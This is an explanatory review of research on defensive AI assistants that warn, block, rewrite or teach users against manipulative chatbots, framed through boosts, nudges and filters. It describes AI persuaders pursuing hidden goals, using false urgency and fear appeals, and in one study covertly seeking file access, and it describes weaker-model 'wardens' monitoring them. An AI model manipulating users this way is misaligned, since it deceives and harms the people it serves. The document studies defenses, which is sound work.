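# Boosting versus filtering: AI assistants that strengthen a person's judgment or substitute for it

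## Two ways an assistant can defend a person against persuasion

A defensive assistant is an AI system that works for its user against other parties' attempts to persuade that user. It can handle messages on the user's behalf, either by judging them or by acting as a filter, which blocks, hides or rewrites them before the user judges them. Or it can provide a boost, an intervention that aims to improve the user's own ability to tell a sound argument from a trick. Either approach may protect the user while the assistant is running, but they differ in what happens when it is off and in how they affect honest messages.

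The persuaders considered here are also AI systems. One chatbot can hold thousands of conversations at once and adapt each to the person in it, whether it works for a scammer, a political campaign or a seller. AI safety researchers also worry that a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, could talk people into serving its own ends. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, included a small version of that case in their experiments, a coding assistant that secretly sought read and write access to the user's whole home directory. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, expect AI agents to expose individuals to manipulation on a larger scale. They also expect well-designed agents to improve human judgment and badly aligned ones to erode the skills of people who rely on them.

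Much persuasion is harmless or useful. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that the target can examine, from manipulation, which gets around the target's reasoning by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. The study of 10,101 people in three countries found that a chatbot could shift beliefs and choices, and it measured how often the model used manipulative cues such as appeals to fear or false urgency. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained such a cue when its instructions called for them. The figure was still 8.8 percent when the model had only a covert goal and an instruction not to deceive, which shows that a persuader can manipulate even when no one has asked it to.

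### One message, five defenses

Suppose Maria has $40,000 in savings and asks an investment platform's chatbot adviser what to do with it. After some friendly conversation, it writes, "The Larkfield Fund returned 9 percent last year. It closes to new money at midnight, and most savers your age have already moved. Put the full amount in tonight and you can stop worrying." The return figure is true, but the deadline is false, the claim about other savers is unsupported, and the message omits the commission the platform earns on the transfer. Wachowiak and colleagues tested a similar situation with real people. Participants chose among three simulated funds with advice from an AI broker, which in the adversarial version steered them toward a worse fund with a high fee.

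A filter can block the message. Maria sees a gap in the conversation, or a line saying that the assistant withheld something, and her money stays where it is. But she has formed no view of the fund, the deadline or the adviser, and she never sees the one true fact in the message.

A filter can also rewrite the message, so that Maria reads only that the Larkfield Fund returned 9 percent last year and that the adviser recommends it. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (Inoshita, 2026) describes such a system for news. A classifier scores each text for anger, fear and surprise, and a language model instructed to keep every fact rewrites it in calmer words. On 800 news texts, the stronger of two rewriting modes cut the average score by 19.3 percent. Scores for world news hardly changed, because words like "explosion" stated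 the facts. Inoshita did not test the system on readers, so the study does not show whether people decide better after reading the calmer version. In Maria's case, a rewriter that keeps every stated fact would also keep the adviser's false deadline, unless it checked facts. If it removed the deadline, Maria would lose evidence about the adviser, because honest advisers seldom need a midnight deadline.

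An adviser is a defensive assistant that leaves messages intact. It would let Maria read the original and add a note that the message uses a deadline to pressure her, that no public notice confirms the fund is closing, and that the platform may profit from the transfer. Wachowiak and colleagues' "warden" works this way, as a separate language model that reads the conversation and sends the user private notes but cannot block anything. Maria still makes the decision, although the assistant has done most of the detecting.

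A Socratic assistant withholds that verdict and instead asks Maria how she could check whether the fund really closes tonight, and who earns money if she moves hers. She can then find out for herself that the deadline is false by phoning the fund's managers, but the questions don't protect her if she ignores them.

With prebunking, an assistant helps Maria weeks earlier, and no assistant is running on the night in question. The assistant has already shown her how false deadlines and claims about what everyone else is doing influence people, and perhaps had her write such a message herself.

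Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, compared several of these ideas in one experiment. They gave 150 people two planning tasks with a chatbot that slipped manipulative steering into its advice. Participants without any defense followed the steered advice 71.7 percent of the time. The rate was 53.7 percent among people who got a warning they could dismiss, 63.0 percent among people who had to type a reply to the warning before going on, and about 60 percent in two groups that had studied the manipulative patterns beforehand. Only the dismissible warning differed from no defense by more than chance could easily explain, and with 30 people in each group the study could have missed smaller effects. The comparison is also uneven, because people in the warning groups chose with the warnings on screen, while those who had studied the patterns chose without help.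 The study did not test how the warning groups would choose once the warnings were gone.

### Judging with the assistant and without it

Most of the dispute between boosting and filtering is about that missing round. Assisted performance is how well people judge while the assistant is helping, and unassisted performance is how well the same people judge new cases without it. The cases have to be new because showing Maria the Larkfield Fund again would test only whether she remembers the warning.

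Educational psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between performance and learning. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, describe a student who crams the night before a test, scores well and soon forgets the material. They define learning by the ability to retain a skill and apply it independently in new situations. They argue that generative AI can also raise performance without learning, because students hand over the checking and evaluating they would have learned from. In a randomized trial by Bastani and colleagues, summarized in *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), roughly 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. Access raised performance during practice by 48 percent, but on a later exam without the model, the students who had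 used it scored 17 percent below those who had not.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) covers a problem closer to Maria's than mathematics homework is. In three sessions over four weeks, 67 participants judged whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or AI-generated. In every session they judged some items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, judged them again, and then judged new items alone. The chatbot raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first.

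Filtering may have caused this decline, but the study cannot establish that because it had no group that did the same tasks without the chatbot. Boredom or fatigue could also have caused it. Accuracy at the start of each session, before any help, fell by 6.8 points, which could be due to chance. The safer interpretation is that four weeks of correct answers taught people little they could use on their own.

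Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, turns the distinction into two quantities that an experiment can estimate:

- Tool-removal cost = accuracy now with the assistant − accuracy now without it
- Epistemic transfer effect = later unassisted accuracy after practice with the assistant − later unassisted accuracy after some other activity

Trattner concedes that the first measure's name is misleading, because the measure covers only what the tool adds at the moment and does not show that anyone has lost a skill. The second measure depends on the comparison group. In Trattner's hypothetical example, people who practiced with an AI later judge 70 percent of new claims correctly by themselves. People who practiced checking claims without AI also reach 70 percent, and people who did no extra practice reach 60. The AI adds 20 points whenever it is on. Its transfer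 effect is zero compared with active practice and 10 points compared with no practice, so whether the tool appears to teach anything depends on what its users would otherwise have done. Trattner calls a large benefit now with no later advantage over the comparison group "verification on loan."

Blocking should be the clearest case of help that lasts only while the assistant is on. Maria avoids the bad fund every time, but she practices nothing, so there is little reason to expect her to do better alone. Questions could help her less at first and more later. They take time, and she may answer some of them badly, but learning research finds that effortful practice often feels harder in the moment and produces more lasting learning. Prebunking has no tool to switch off, so all of its benefit must show in how well she does unassisted. These are predictions, and experiments do not always confirm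 them.

Maria's unassisted performance matters more when persuaders will often reach her without the assistant. If a filter covered every channel and never failed, her unassisted performance would matter little in practice. But if the Larkfield pitch can also arrive by telephone or from a friend whom the same chatbot persuaded, her unassisted performance may decide whether she keeps her savings.

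### Discernment and general suspicion

Either measure can mislead if it counts only the manipulation that people resist. Someone who receives five honest and five manipulative messages and rejects all ten resists every manipulation, but also rejects every honest message. That person is right half the time, the same as someone who believes all ten.

| Response to the ten messages | Manipulative messages rejected | Honest messages accepted | Correct overall | Discernment |
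|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects all | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Accepts all | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Rejects four manipulative and one honest | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 0.6 |

Discernment here is the share of honest messages accepted minus the share of manipulative messages accepted. When people give ratings instead of yes-or-no answers, researchers subtract the average rating of false claims from the average rating of true ones. Someone who rates every claim 2 out of 7 scores zero, as does someone who rates every claim 6. Rejecting honest messages can cause harm. If Maria has learned only to distrust urgency, she will ignore her bank's honest, urgent warning that a stranger is using her card.

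An experiment must include honest messages to show whether a defense improves people's judgment or just makes them distrust everything. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the interface marked manipulative replies and offered an explanation of the tactic and its possible motive. On a 100-point scale, beliefs moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's aim without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them. This is strong evidence that the disclosures protected people, but every participant used a manipulative chatbot, so people who stopped believing anything it wrote would have produced the same result.

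Wachowiak and colleagues included honest agents in two of the four decisions that each participant made. The warden cut the manipulative agents' success from 65.4 to 30.4 percent of decisions and the honest agents' success by 8.6 percentage points, so users became better at telling the two apart but also somewhat more suspicious. Part of the honest agents' loss came in the investment scenario, where the warden sometimes described an honest broker's interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation. For Maria, that would be a false alarm about an honest message.

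Training can go wrong in the same way, because learning about manipulation does not automatically teach people to recognize honesty. Signal detection theory separates discrimination (how well a person tells true from false) from response bias (how readily the person says "false" to anything). *Beyond Belief* (2026) applies this distinction to language models reading misinformation, and most of the interventions it tested changed bias more than discrimination. Results for people are mixed. *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (2025) reports that brief tips helped participants detect AI-generated images without making them doubt authentic ones. It contrasts this with an earlier experiment by Chen and colleagues in which repeated training led people to call more images fake, probably because the training contained no real images. In *A misinformation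 playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a briefing for human evaluators did not significantly raise their average discernment.

Choosing a defense for Maria raises several questions. Is a warning a boost, a filter, or a nudge (a change to the setting of a choice that leaves every option open)? How well do warnings, blocks and rewrites work in live conversation, and how many honest messages do they wrongly flag, block or change? Does training given weeks earlier still work on the night she needs it, and what can be learned from phishing, where employers have long both trained staff and filtered their email? Would a year of using a filter make Maria worse at spotting pressure, and could questions and guided practice prevent that? What happens to her when the filter misses a message, or when persuaders become far more skillful than any human? Who ends up with neither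 defense? Which design leaves her most in control of how she forms her beliefs, including when she relies on others? Can a single assistant protect her tonight and also teach her enough that she needs it less next year?

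## What makes a defence a boost, a nudge or a filter

"Boost" and "nudge" come from public policy research, where they describe ways for a government to influence what people do without laws, taxes or payments. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made the nudge famous in a 2008 book, define it as any feature of the setting in which people choose that predictably changes what they do, as long as it rules out no options, barely changes economic incentives, and is easy to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) argue in *Nudging and Boosting* that interventions that aim to improve people's competence need a separate name, "boosts". People decide for themselves whether and how to use that competence.

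Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff compare nudges and boosts with an example about retirement savings. The nudge is Save More Tomorrow, a program by Thaler and the economist Shlomo Benartzi in which employees commit in advance to paying more into their pensions each time their salary rises. It exploits two weaknesses, because people find it easier to give up money they will receive later and seldom leave a plan once they have joined. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff sketch a boost with the same goal, which would teach simple rules for saving and help people feel connected to their older selves, for instance by showing them computer-aged pictures of their faces. They don't claim that this would raise savings more than the nudge does.

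Boosts can be short-term or long-term. Herzog and Hertwig (2025) illustrate the difference with a medical example in *Boosting*, a review of the field. In a clinic, 10 percent of walk-in patients have sepsis. A certain set of symptoms appears in 80 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without it. The chance that a patient with these symptoms has sepsis is easier to see in counts. Out of 100 patients, 10 have sepsis, and 8 of those have the symptoms. Of the other 90, 9 have the symptoms. So 8 of the 17 patients with symptoms, or 47 percent, have sepsis. A health authority that presents the numbers this way gives a short-term boost, which helps with the problem at hand. Teaching people to turn percentages into counts themselves is a long-term boost. In an experiment by Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer, such training took less than two hours, and people's performance had not dropped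 15 weeks later.

The same skill would help Maria interpret an assistant's warnings. Suppose one message in ten is manipulative, and the assistant flags 80 percent of the manipulative messages and 10 percent of the honest ones. Then fewer than half of the messages it flags are manipulative.

### When to boost and when to nudge

*When to consider boosting* (Hertwig, 2017) gives policymakers six rules for choosing between nudging and boosting. Nudging is likely to be more efficient when people lack the ability or motivation to learn. Boosting is less prone to error when policymakers don't know what people want, or when people want different or conflicting things. Boosting is also preferable when a nudge would work only if nobody noticed it, when governments or companies do not act in people's interests, and when the aim is lasting behavior that carries over to new settings. If either approach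 risks unwanted side effects, policymakers should consider the other. Herzog and Hertwig turn most of these rules into a checklist for nudging, on which a single "yes" makes a nudge questionable. They also accept that boosts may do less for people with less education, because every boost needs some ability and motivation.

These rules conflict in Maria's case. The platform's adviser earns a commission, and only Maria knows how much risk she can bear and when she will need the money. Both facts favor boosting. But late at night, tired and worried about a deadline, she may not want to learn anything, and then a boost would fail. Hertwig treats people's motivation and the designer's good intentions as requirements, so other advantages can't make up for the lack of either. Herzog and Hertwig allow that neither approach will work in some settings, and the case for a filter, or for a law against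 false deadlines, is strongest there.

### Why a filter is neither

Hertwig puts mandates and bans, which restrict or remove options, in a separate category from nudges and boosts. A filter resembles a ban because it takes something away, but a defender of filters could reply that it takes away only a message. The Larkfield Fund is still on sale after the filter blocks the pitch, so on a strict reading Maria has all the options she had before, and the filter has only nudged her toward leaving her money where it is.

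Calling the filter a nudge is too generous, because reading the message and judging it was one of Maria's options, and the filter removed it. A nudge must also be easy to avoid, and she can't easily avoid a block that she doesn't know about. A cafeteria that moves the cake to a back shelf is nudging, because anyone who looks can still find the cake. Rewriting the message without telling Maria is even further from a nudge, because she believes she is reading the adviser's own words and has no reason to look for the original.

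A filter works without Maria learning or doing anything, so it is not a boost either. But a designer can make it more like a nudge by having the assistant tell Maria when it has withheld a message and let her see the original with one click. She then has almost as much freedom to choose as the cafeteria's customers.

### Three tests

Removing a defence is the most direct way to find out what kind it is. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose this as a practical rule for policies that work. If behaviour reverts after the policy is removed, the policy was probably a nudge, and if the behaviour persists, it was more likely a boost. They add that a nudge people meet every day can create a habit that survives its removal, and they say such a nudge has become a boost. Short-term boosts fail this test because their benefit ends when the help does. Herzog and Hertwig therefore predict lasting effects only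 for long-term boosts, and they note that very few studies have measured how long the effects of boosts last.

For defences against manipulation, the removal test also has to include honest messages, because people can keep a general suspicion after the assistant is removed, just as they can keep a skill.

A second test is whether the defence can work on someone who does nothing. Default enrolment in a pension plan and filters both can, but a boost requires people to pay attention and cooperate, and they can refuse. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff argue that boosts therefore respect autonomy more than nudges do. The test does not separate boosts from what Sunstein calls educative nudges, such as warnings, reminders and nutrition labels, because people have to read those too. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff concede that educative nudges and short-term boosts largely overlap. Sunstein goes further and writes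 that "some of the best nudges are boosts."

The last test is how much the designer must know about the user's goals. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) compare the assumptions behind nudges and boosts. A nudge designer has to know what people want and how widely they share that goal, or the nudge will push some of them the wrong way. Someone who teaches statistics needs to know much less, because learners apply the skill to their own goals. A filter designer needs to know at least as much about users' goals as a nudge designer does. To block a pitch for a risky fund, for example, the designer has to assume that Maria doesn't want a risky fund.

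### Six hard cases

| Defense | Does the effect outlast removal? | Must the user take part? | Must the designer know the user's goals? | Closest label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam folder | No | No | Yes | Filter with an easy way back |
| Fact box | Probably little | Yes, by reading | Hardly | Short-term boost |
| Warning that names the tactic | Uncertain | Yes, by reading | Partly | Short-term boost or educative nudge |
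| Filter the user configured | No | Yes, when setting it up | No, the user supplies them | Filter and self-nudge |
| Socratic question | Uncertain | Yes, by answering | Hardly, unless the question is leading | Boost, short-term or long-term |
| Prebunking video | Yes, if it works at all | Yes, by watching | Hardly | Long-term boost |

A spam folder is a filter because it hides messages before the user judges them. But the user can still open the folder and read every message at any time. It works like a nudge for someone who checks it weekly, since it only makes some mail less prominent, but like a block for someone who has forgotten it exists.

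Fact boxes present the benefits and harms of a choice in a short table. Herzog and Hertwig describe one for prostate cancer screening, which gives the numbers of deaths, false alarms and unnecessary treatments among screened and unscreened men. It does not recommend either choice. A fact box for Maria could list the Larkfield Fund's return, fees, closing date and sales commission next to those of two other funds. She would still have to read it, and it would help her only with this choice unless she learned to look up the same facts for the next fund.

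Whether a warning is a boost, a nudge or a filter depends on how it works on the reader. Maria can obey a red "high risk" banner by trusting the assistant, without understanding anything about the message. A note that the deadline is a pressure tactic, with a sentence on how false deadlines work, gives her something she could use next time. To find out whether people would use it, researchers have to test them after the warnings stop.

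Suppose instead that Maria tells her assistant to hold every investment offer for 24 hours. Herzog and Hertwig would call this self-nudging, in which people use what they know about influence to arrange their own surroundings, and they count it as a boost. One of their examples is the phone app one sec, which makes people wait a few seconds before it opens an app that they want to use less. After six weeks, users opened those apps 57 percent less. The effect depends on keeping one sec installed, so something Herzog and Hertwig count as a boost can still fail the removal test. Maria's rule would improve how she manages her attention, but it might not help her recognize a false deadline. Hertwig also requires self-nudgers to understand how the nudge works as well as its designer does. A user who accepts a filter's default settings doesn't have that understanding.

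Socratic questions require the most from the user, because they have no effect until she answers. "How could you check whether the fund closes tonight?" lets Maria choose her own goal, whereas "Do you really want to gamble with your savings?" steers her much as a nudge would, despite being phrased as a question. A good question becomes a long-term boost if she starts asking it without the assistant.

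A prebunking video is useful only if it passes the removal test, meaning that its effect lasts after the video ends. Herzog and Hertwig report that, in controlled experiments and on YouTube, short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language made people better at recognizing manipulation and at telling trustworthy from untrustworthy content. The designer needs to know little about viewers' goals beyond assuming that they don't want to be tricked, but does decide which techniques count as tricks.

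### How much each approach depends on a benevolent designer

The designer of a defensive assistant may be careless or have interests of its own. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig argue that boosting is safer then. People have to engage with a boost, so they can in principle notice that it is defective and ask for something better. People who don't know they are being nudged cannot complain about a bad nudge, whether its designer made a mistake or meant to exploit them.

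They illustrate the difference with two true statements about a cancer test. A leaflet can say that the test cuts the chance of dying from the cancer over ten years by about a third, or from about 3 in 1,000 to about 2 in 1,000. In a study by Sarfati and colleagues, 80 percent of people who read the first wording would probably have taken the test, compared with 53 percent for the second. A health agency that wanted more people to take the test could use the first wording as a nudge, and so could a company selling an expensive test that few people need. Someone who has learned to ask "a third of what?" can see through the wording in both cases.

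Filters do worse than nudges here, because Maria never sees the messages a filter blocks and so can't tell whether it blocks the right ones. If the investment platform supplied the filter, the filter could block competitors' offers and let through pitches from the platform's own adviser.

Boosts still depend on their designers to some extent. The platform could teach Maria true and useful things about telephone scams without ever mentioning sales commissions, and she would have trouble noticing the omission. A designer may also prefer not to teach at all. Hertwig describes a game-theoretic analysis, done with Michael Ryall, in which policymakers who could permanently rid people of a bias may choose not to, because they might want to exploit it later. A company that charges a monthly fee for a filter has a similar reason not to teach its customers to do without one.

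### Bovens's objections

In *Moving from nudging to boosting* (2025), Hertwig, Michie and colleagues call for replacing the nudge approach, which they say treats people as deficient, with one that builds their abilities. In his response, *The ethics of boost* (2025), the philosopher Luc Bovens doubts that boosting is morally superior.

One of Bovens's objections is that better understanding can lead to more deaths. For every 200 women who go for breast cancer screening, it saves one life, and three women are treated for a cancer that would never have threatened them. Britain's National Health Service (NHS) prints these figures in its leaflet, but it declined to publish a graphic that set out the benefits and harms in more detail. Bovens suspects that the NHS feared putting women off. If the graphic did put women off, he argues, it might be right to give up some public understanding so that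 more women survive. Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, answer that the graphic was incomplete because it left out false positives. They would not leave such trade-offs to a medical industry with a financial interest, or to officials who overlook how much people's preferences differ. This is a good argument about who should decide, but it doesn't remove the conflict, since adding false positives might put off even more women. The same conflict arises for Maria, who might read a perfect explanation of the fund's fees, still invest, and lose money that a filter would have saved.

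Bovens also questions self-nudging. If Maria builds her capacities by nudging herself, he sees no reason why she wouldn't also build them by authorizing someone else to nudge her, such as a spouse who plans healthy meals or an elected government. By this reasoning, almost any filter that a user knowingly agrees to would be a boost. Hertwig and colleagues don't address this argument in their reply. The best response is probably to specify which competence a defence is meant to build. Delegating well is a skill, but it is a different skill from recognizing manipulation, and an experiment that measures one provides little evidence about the other.

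Bovens's remaining worry is distraction. He cites the behavioral scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein, who argue that interventions aimed at individuals crowd out changes to the system, because politicians and business leaders like to pass responsibility to individuals. Herzog and Hertwig acknowledge this risk and give the example of credit card companies that promoted financial literacy classes in schools, which critics see as a way to avoid regulation. An investment platform could likewise offer lessons on false deadlines while its chatbot kept inventing them. Hertwig and colleagues reply that boosts belong in a wider set of policies and that they do not oppose seatbelt laws or tobacco taxes. Herzog and Hertwig see competent citizens as a first line of response while slower measures such as regulation catch up. These replies answer the charge that boosting is meant to replace regulation,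 but the exchange leaves open whether boosting weakens political support for regulation in practice.

Bovens concludes that calling a policy a boost or a nudge does not make it better, and Sims and Müller (2018), in *Nudge versus Boost*, call the contrast "a distinction without a normative difference." Hertwig and colleagues defend the labels because they show the assumptions behind a policy. For defensive assistants, the labels are most useful as predictions. A company that calls its assistant a long-term boost is claiming that people who have used it will judge new messages better even when they no longer have it, and an experiment can test that.

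## Assistants that warn, block or rewrite during the conversation

Researchers have tested live defensive assistants mostly for assisted performance. They put a manipulative chatbot and an assistant into the same conversation and measure how far people move toward the chatbot's goal. Nearly all the assistants tested this way are advisers. Studies of assistants that block or rewrite messages tend to measure other things, such as a detector's accuracy or people's feelings about political opponents.

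### What happens at each turn

After each message from the persuader, the warden that Wachowiak and colleagues built reads the whole conversation so far, but not the persuader's private reasoning. It then either sends the user a note that the persuader never sees or stays silent, and the user replies.

The warden's instructions list the grounds for sending a note, including false urgency, a claim to authority the sender doesn't have, appeals to guilt, pressure that grows after the user resists, and signs that the user is giving way. The warden should stay silent when a request looks routine, the user is already handling the situation well, or its suspicion is speculative. Each note gives a risk level, medium or high, and a warning of two or three sentences that suggests one concrete action. In Maria's chat, the midnight deadline would justify a note, which might advise her to phone the fund's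 managers before transferring anything.

An assistant that blocks or rewrites messages has to read and judge each one, just as one that only warns does, but its mistakes are harder to undo. If the warden wrongly warns Maria about an honest message, she can still read it and disagree with the warning. If it wrongly blocks the message, she doesn't get to read it, and if it wrongly rewrites the message, she reads words the sender never wrote. The assistant also has to finish judging each message before she sees it, so every message arrives late.

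### Wardens in four decisions

In Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment, 120 people each made four decisions, chatting with an AI agent for 9 to 11 turns before each one. Two of the agents had a hidden goal and two were honest. Some participants had a warden for all four decisions and the others never had one. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the manipulative agent, and an older, weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played the warden. Overall, the manipulative agents succeeded 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent with one, though the size of the drop varied by decision.

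| Decision | What the manipulative agent wanted | Fall in its success with a warden | What the warden did when the agent was honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a fund | A worse fund with a high broker fee | 45 points | Made some users more cautious than their goal called for |
| Giving a coding agent access to files | The user's whole home directory | 39 points | Led users to offer less access, such as single files |
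| Choosing a strategy to pitch to a board | A bold plan with a lower likely payoff | 38 points | Moved users toward the better plan |
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 points, which could be due to chance | Often mistook a discussion of trade-offs for steering |

The warden did worst in the hiring decision, both with dishonest colleagues and with honest ones. One likely reason is that the two behave much alike on a hiring committee, since both raise doubts about candidates and argue for their favorites. In the fund decision, the warden could tell users to rely on their own calculation of expected returns, but it still raised false alarms. When an honest broker kept recommending the best fund, the warden told the user that the broker's "leading question is designed to guide your response."

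### What false alarms cost

Wardens reduced the manipulative agents' success by 35 percentage points, but participants talking to honest agents made the right decision 8.6 points less often when they had a warden. Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative. The share is probably much lower in ordinary use, so the loss with honest agents would matter more there.

Suppose 10 out of 1,000 conversations are manipulative. At the rates in the experiment, the warden would prevent between three and four bad decisions in those 10 conversations, and it would spoil about 85 decisions in the other 990. If both kinds of mistake cost the same, the warden does more good than harm only when the manipulative share p satisfies

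35.0 × p > 8.6 × (1 − p),

which means that p must exceed about 20 percent. If being manipulated costs ten times as much as turning down good advice, the threshold falls to about 2.4 percent.

This calculation probably makes the warden look worse than it is. In the file decision, the 8.6 points include people who offered a narrower permission, which is often sensible. Maria could also switch the warden on only for conversations about money, where manipulation is more common. The figure is uncertain because it comes from 120 people and false alarms were an exploratory question in the study. Still, Wachowiak and colleagues regard false alarms as the main obstacle to using wardens in practice.

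### Weak wardens against strong persuaders

To vary the warden's strength, Wachowiak and colleagues replaced the human user with a language model and ran 16,212 simulated interactions across 14 kinds of decision. The main comparison used a strong, a mid-tier and a weak model from each of seven model families, with the strongest as the persuader and the weakest as its target. Without a warden, the persuader reached its hidden goal in 34.7 percent of conversations. The rate fell to 13.5 percent with a warden as weak as the target, 12.8 percent with a mid-tier warden and 10.8 percent with a warden as capable as the persuader.

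Most of the protection came from having any warden at all. This matters for AI safety, where one worry is that people will have to oversee models more capable than any overseer they can trust. A weaker model that only has to detect pressure may be enough for part of that job. Because a warden reads everything, Wachowiak and colleagues suggest running a small model on the user's own device to keep conversations private.

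False alarms also did more harm in the simulations, where honest agents' success fell by 14.8 points. On the equal-weight calculation above, about 40 percent of conversations would have to be manipulative for the warden to be worthwhile. The simulated users resembled people only roughly. They followed the warden's advice against manipulative agents much more closely than human participants did, and no single model predicted human decisions well. Wachowiak and colleagues recommend the simulations for comparing designs and don't treat them as estimates of how easily people are manipulated.

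In one such comparison, the warden could send only a fixed notice that the conversation was risky, with no explanation. The persuader's success rate was 23 percentage points higher than when the warden could write full notes. If people respond the same way, much of the benefit comes from the explanation and the suggested action. The experiment with human participants can't show whether this is true, because every participant with a warden got full notes. Some of the effect in that experiment may have come from participants knowing that a warden was watching.

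### DISARM and its perfect detector

Smith and colleagues tested more detailed warnings with their interface, DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, the user sees a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. From then on, each manipulative reply has a small tag that labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users who click on the reply see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it may be influencing them, and the hidden motive it may serve. An earlier prototype also had a panel beside the chat that listed every tactic and motive detected so far. The 12 people who tried the prototype rarely used the panel, and some found it overwhelming, so the researchers replaced it with a short summary that users can open.

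In the main experiment, people chose a topic they wanted advice on and exchanged seven to ten messages with a chatbot that tried to strengthen a harmful belief. DISARM cut the movement toward the chatbot's goal from 15.3 to 3.3 points. Adjusted for topic, the difference was 12.1 points (95 percent confidence interval 7.9 to 16.3).

These disclosures came from the chatbot itself, so DISARM did not have to detect anything. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a private plan with at most one tactic and one hidden motive, and the interface turned that plan into the labels. Smith and colleagues designed it this way to separate the effect of disclosure from the accuracy of a detector. A real defensive assistant would not have access to a scammer's plan.

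They also tried building a detector that read only the conversation, and it failed. Two of the researchers independently labeled 100 replies, and their agreement was moderate, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. A language model's kappa with the researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11, close to chance. The 12-point benefit therefore shows what accurate labels can do, and a product built today would probably do worse.

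Wachowiak and colleagues' warden read only the conversation, and it worked. The two results are compatible because the tasks differ. DISARM's detector had to pick the right tactic from a list of 17, which even the researchers found hard. The warden only had to decide whether someone was pushing the user and describe how, so it could help without naming the tactic correctly.

The experiment included no honest chatbot, so it could not measure how often DISARM raises false alarms. After the study, participants in both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before, and the belief that AI assistants have their users' best interests in mind fell further among people who had used DISARM. Some of the suspicion of one bad chatbot may have spread to others. The opening notice may also account for much of DISARM's effect, since Smith and colleagues did not test it separately from the tags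 and explanations.

A similar disclosure worked without labels on individual tactics. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found, in an experiment with 1,500 people, that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its effect on attitudes toward a policy. This approach needs no detector, but someone who knows the chatbot's purpose has to reveal it. A law could require a political campaign to do so but would do little against a scammer.

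### Warnings that keep people in the conversation

Smith and colleagues read all 1,927 messages that participants sent while using DISARM. In 40.5 percent of them, people went along with the chatbot without any sign of resistance. They questioned its motives in 4.6 percent and disputed its claims about six times as often. People who went along more often tended to move further toward the chatbot's goal, although those who were easier to persuade may have been less inclined to argue.

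This leads Smith and colleagues to worry that a warning system can become a "protective honeypot": users may take the marking of manipulation to mean that it is now safe to keep talking. Maria might see a tag under each of the adviser's messages, feel able to handle it, and stay in a conversation she would be better off leaving. The experiment could not show whether this happens, because participants had to send at least seven messages. Their intention to act on the advice fell less than their trust in the chatbot's intentions, so some people may have distrusted the adviser and still planned to follow its advice.

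Smith and colleagues suggest that stronger manipulation should trigger stronger responses, including clear ways out, such as starting a new conversation, switching to another assistant or asking a person. They also argue that the manipulative system should have to change. If an AI company can read its model's plans, it could block a manipulative reply before the user sees it, but this would work only for companies willing to police their own products.

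### Tools that rewrite and hide text

*VIGIL* (Kang, Noels and De Bie, 2026) describes a browser extension that comes close to a complete rewriting assistant. It looks for 14 kinds of wording that exploit cognitive biases, such as loaded language, and underlines them on news sites and X. The user can have a language model replace the passage with calmer wording and can restore the original with one click. In automatic mode, the extension covers each new post while the model works, then shows the rewritten version or hides the post. The user can therefore read without ever seeing the original wording.

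On a benchmark of news articles that people had labeled for propaganda techniques, 62.6 percent of the techniques Vigil reported matched the labels. Its overall score implies that it found fewer than half of the labeled techniques. Kang and colleagues tuned it to raise fewer false alarms and miss more techniques, because they think false alarms damage users' trust more than misses do. Even so, more than a third of its reports were wrong by this standard, which matters more in automatic mode, where the user has not seen the original text and cannot object. Vigil typically took three to four seconds per text, which is tolerable for a news page but awkward for a chat. Kang and colleagues left user studies, and tests of whether the rewrites keep the original meaning, to future work.

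In *From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026), researchers had a language model rewrite harmful comments, and the emotional tone often moved from negative toward neutral or positive. As in Inoshita's study of news, a model rated the tone, so the result doesn't show how the rewrites would affect what readers believe or do.

### Phone scam detectors

Phone scams are closer to Maria's case, because a caller is trying to take someone's money in real time. But scam detectors usually warn the user and leave the call connected. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 571 Korean cases in which scammers posed as prosecutors. At each stage of a call, the model predicts what the scammer will try next and shows the prediction to the user.

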